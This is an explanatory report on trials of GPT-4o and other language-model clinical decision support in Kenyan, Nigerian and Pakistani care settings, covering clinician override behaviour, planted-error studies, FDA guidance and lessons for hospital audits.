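The best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most of its patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green check mark means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which she has to acknowledge, but she doesn't have to change anything.

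Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The table's error rates without the tool are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Rate without the tool | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period |
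|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 28% | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, clinicians seemed to ignore many of the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the visit was still red at its last check. The share began at 35% to 40%, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it. The software ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. Managers then began an active rollout, in which respected colleagues coached clinicians on the tool and each clinician learned her own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among her peers. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

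The improvement can't all be attributed to coaching and ranking, because Penda's engineers also fixed problems with the software at about the same time. During the first month it was often slow, and red alerts did not always appear. One infant with low oxygen died that month after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

A clinician can also clear a red alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient differently. Notes did get longer, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors work there.

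### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at Penda that measured patients' outcomes. It included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Only 196 patients had a treatment failure, too few to measure a small effect.

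Clinicians with the tool wrote better records, and reviewers were more likely to consider their treatment plans appropriate. But about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, so even a real improvement in prescribing would have changed few outcomes.

An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them. The panel judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered only 28.4% of their decisions justified. These clinicians still made the old mistake of setting aside good warnings, although the software was far more accurate than most drug databases.

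Many of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who accepted only part of the advice, which a drug alert hardly allows. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. A clinician might order the test that the software suggested but keep the unnecessary antibiotic. A log that recorded such responses as "accepted" would hide most of the unjustified decisions.

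This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the low adherence. Optional advice can still help. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who checked an infant's heart after a yellow alert and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the problem.

### Choosing among recommendations in Nigeria

A clinician who follows only part of the advice may be picking out the good parts. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician examined each patient separately, then compared the health worker's plans from before and after the comments without knowing which was which. The physician's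 own plan determined the patient's treatment.

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as toward it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they chose ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the good and bad changes largely canceled out. Physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones.

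Health workers reported an error by the model in 0.5% of visits, when doing so required a written explanation. But in a survey at the end of the study, 10 of 18 said that its feedback had contained errors. As with override menus, responses on the form seem to have depended on how much effort an answer took as well as on what the clinician thought.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients and judged that the model's help lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics may have given more weight to long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or the model may have improved the notes more than the care. If the second explanation is right, chart review, the standard method for judging overrides, will overstate the benefit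 of any system that helps write the chart.

### Physicians who receive deliberately wrong advice

In these clinics the model's errors occurred naturally, so researchers could not control when clinicians saw them. Other teams have planted errors. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group that received unaltered recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss averaged about 24 points on those cases.

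The trial compared wrong advice with normal advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from physicians losing useful help rather than being misled. There were also errors in half of the cases, far more than a good system would make. This could exaggerate the total harm, but it also gave physicians more reason for suspicion than they would have in practice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites the trial and describes the same danger in its title.

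Explaining an AI's recommendations may not keep clinicians from being misled by bad ones. In an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarizes, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Specialists who can inspect the evidence themselves may be harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists read lung tissue slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist made an error that met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake, although the pathologists would have misread some of those slides anyway. They could also check the AI's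 answer against the slide, whereas a doctor reviewing a plan built on someone else's notes may have no such evidence to consult.

### The FDA's test of independent review

Under a 2016 US statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate decision support software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the criteria.

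According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, patient population and required data, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The agency now also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is (National Law Review). It holds that clinicians may be unable to review advice independently when time is critical, but it does not define "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

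The evidence on overrides shows that giving clinicians the opportunity to review a recommendation doesn't guarantee that they will review it properly. The basis of a drug interaction alert is very easy to review, yet clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital wrongly overrode most alerts for the most severe interactions. A doctor with 20 patients waiting may have no more time for a routine prescription decision than for an emergency, even though the decision isn't medically urgent.

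The basis a language model states for its diagnosis can mislead. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. An explanation helps a doctor review a diagnosis if it points her to evidence she can check, such as a laboratory result. An explanation that only makes the diagnosis sound more plausible formally meets the criterion but makes her less likely to judge independently.

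The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will not enforce device rules if that recommendation is clinically appropriate. A doctor can approve a single recommendation without considering alternatives, while a list of options requires her to choose.

The criterion only determines which software needs device regulation, and the FDA doesn't present it as proof that review works. A better test would have the developer show typical clinicians a realistic mixture of right and wrong recommendations and report how often they rejected each kind. Those two rates, together with the system's accuracy, would show whether review improves on the system alone. The test would cost more than a label, so the FDA might reserve it for software whose mistakes could seriously injure patients.

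### Which lessons carry over

Hospitals should still judge whether clinicians' responses are appropriate, but they can no longer focus on overrides. In the strong-system example, 122 decisions are wrong after review. The clinician overrode the system in 46 of them and accepted its wrong answer in the other 76. An audit also needs evidence from outside the chart, such as later test results or a second examination, because the model may have improved the notes without improving the care.

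Limiting the volume of AI advice matters as much as limiting the volume of drug alerts. In early tests at Penda, red pop-ups appeared for missing patient-history details that clinicians there seldom recorded, and acknowledging one alert could trigger another. Penda raised the threshold for the warnings about missing history and fixed the repeating alerts. In Nigeria, 8 of 18 health workers found the model's advice too long. Accurate advice can also go unused. For example, emergency physicians opened an AI tool less often as their shifts went on.

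Disagreements are the most informative cases to audit, provided the hospital knows what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. In the Nigerian study, health workers recorded this by writing a plan first. The TREWS sepsis alerts showed that recording a judgment is practical on a ward. Writing a plan first for every patient would take too long, but a hospital could do it for a random sample, with reviewers who don't know which answer came from the system. If clinicians were right in 60 of 100 sampled disagreements and the system in the other 40, the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' share would run from about 50% to 70%, barely enough to conclude that clinicians should make the final decision.

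A falling override rate for drug alerts may mean that the hospital has removed useless warnings. If clinicians start overriding a language model less often, its advice may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. The override rate doesn't show which has happened, and a failure to check is more dangerous when the model drafts the treatment plan.

Raising accuracy is also a less complete remedy for language models than for drug alerts. It gives clinicians more reason to read the alerts, but less reason to look for a model's mistakes. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a reviewer has to check an average of 100 recommendations instead of 10 to find one error. Hospitals will probably get more from careful review of a few cases, such as treatments that are hard to reverse, than from quick approval of every case.

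Social pressure needs similar caution. Ranking clinicians by unresolved red alerts was reasonable at Penda, where nearly all the advice was sound and most of the clinicians' decisions about it were wrong. The same ranking would discourage clinicians from rejecting the rare recommendation that could kill a patient. A hospital could offset this by adding simulated patients for whom the model's advice contains a known error, and crediting clinicians who catch it.
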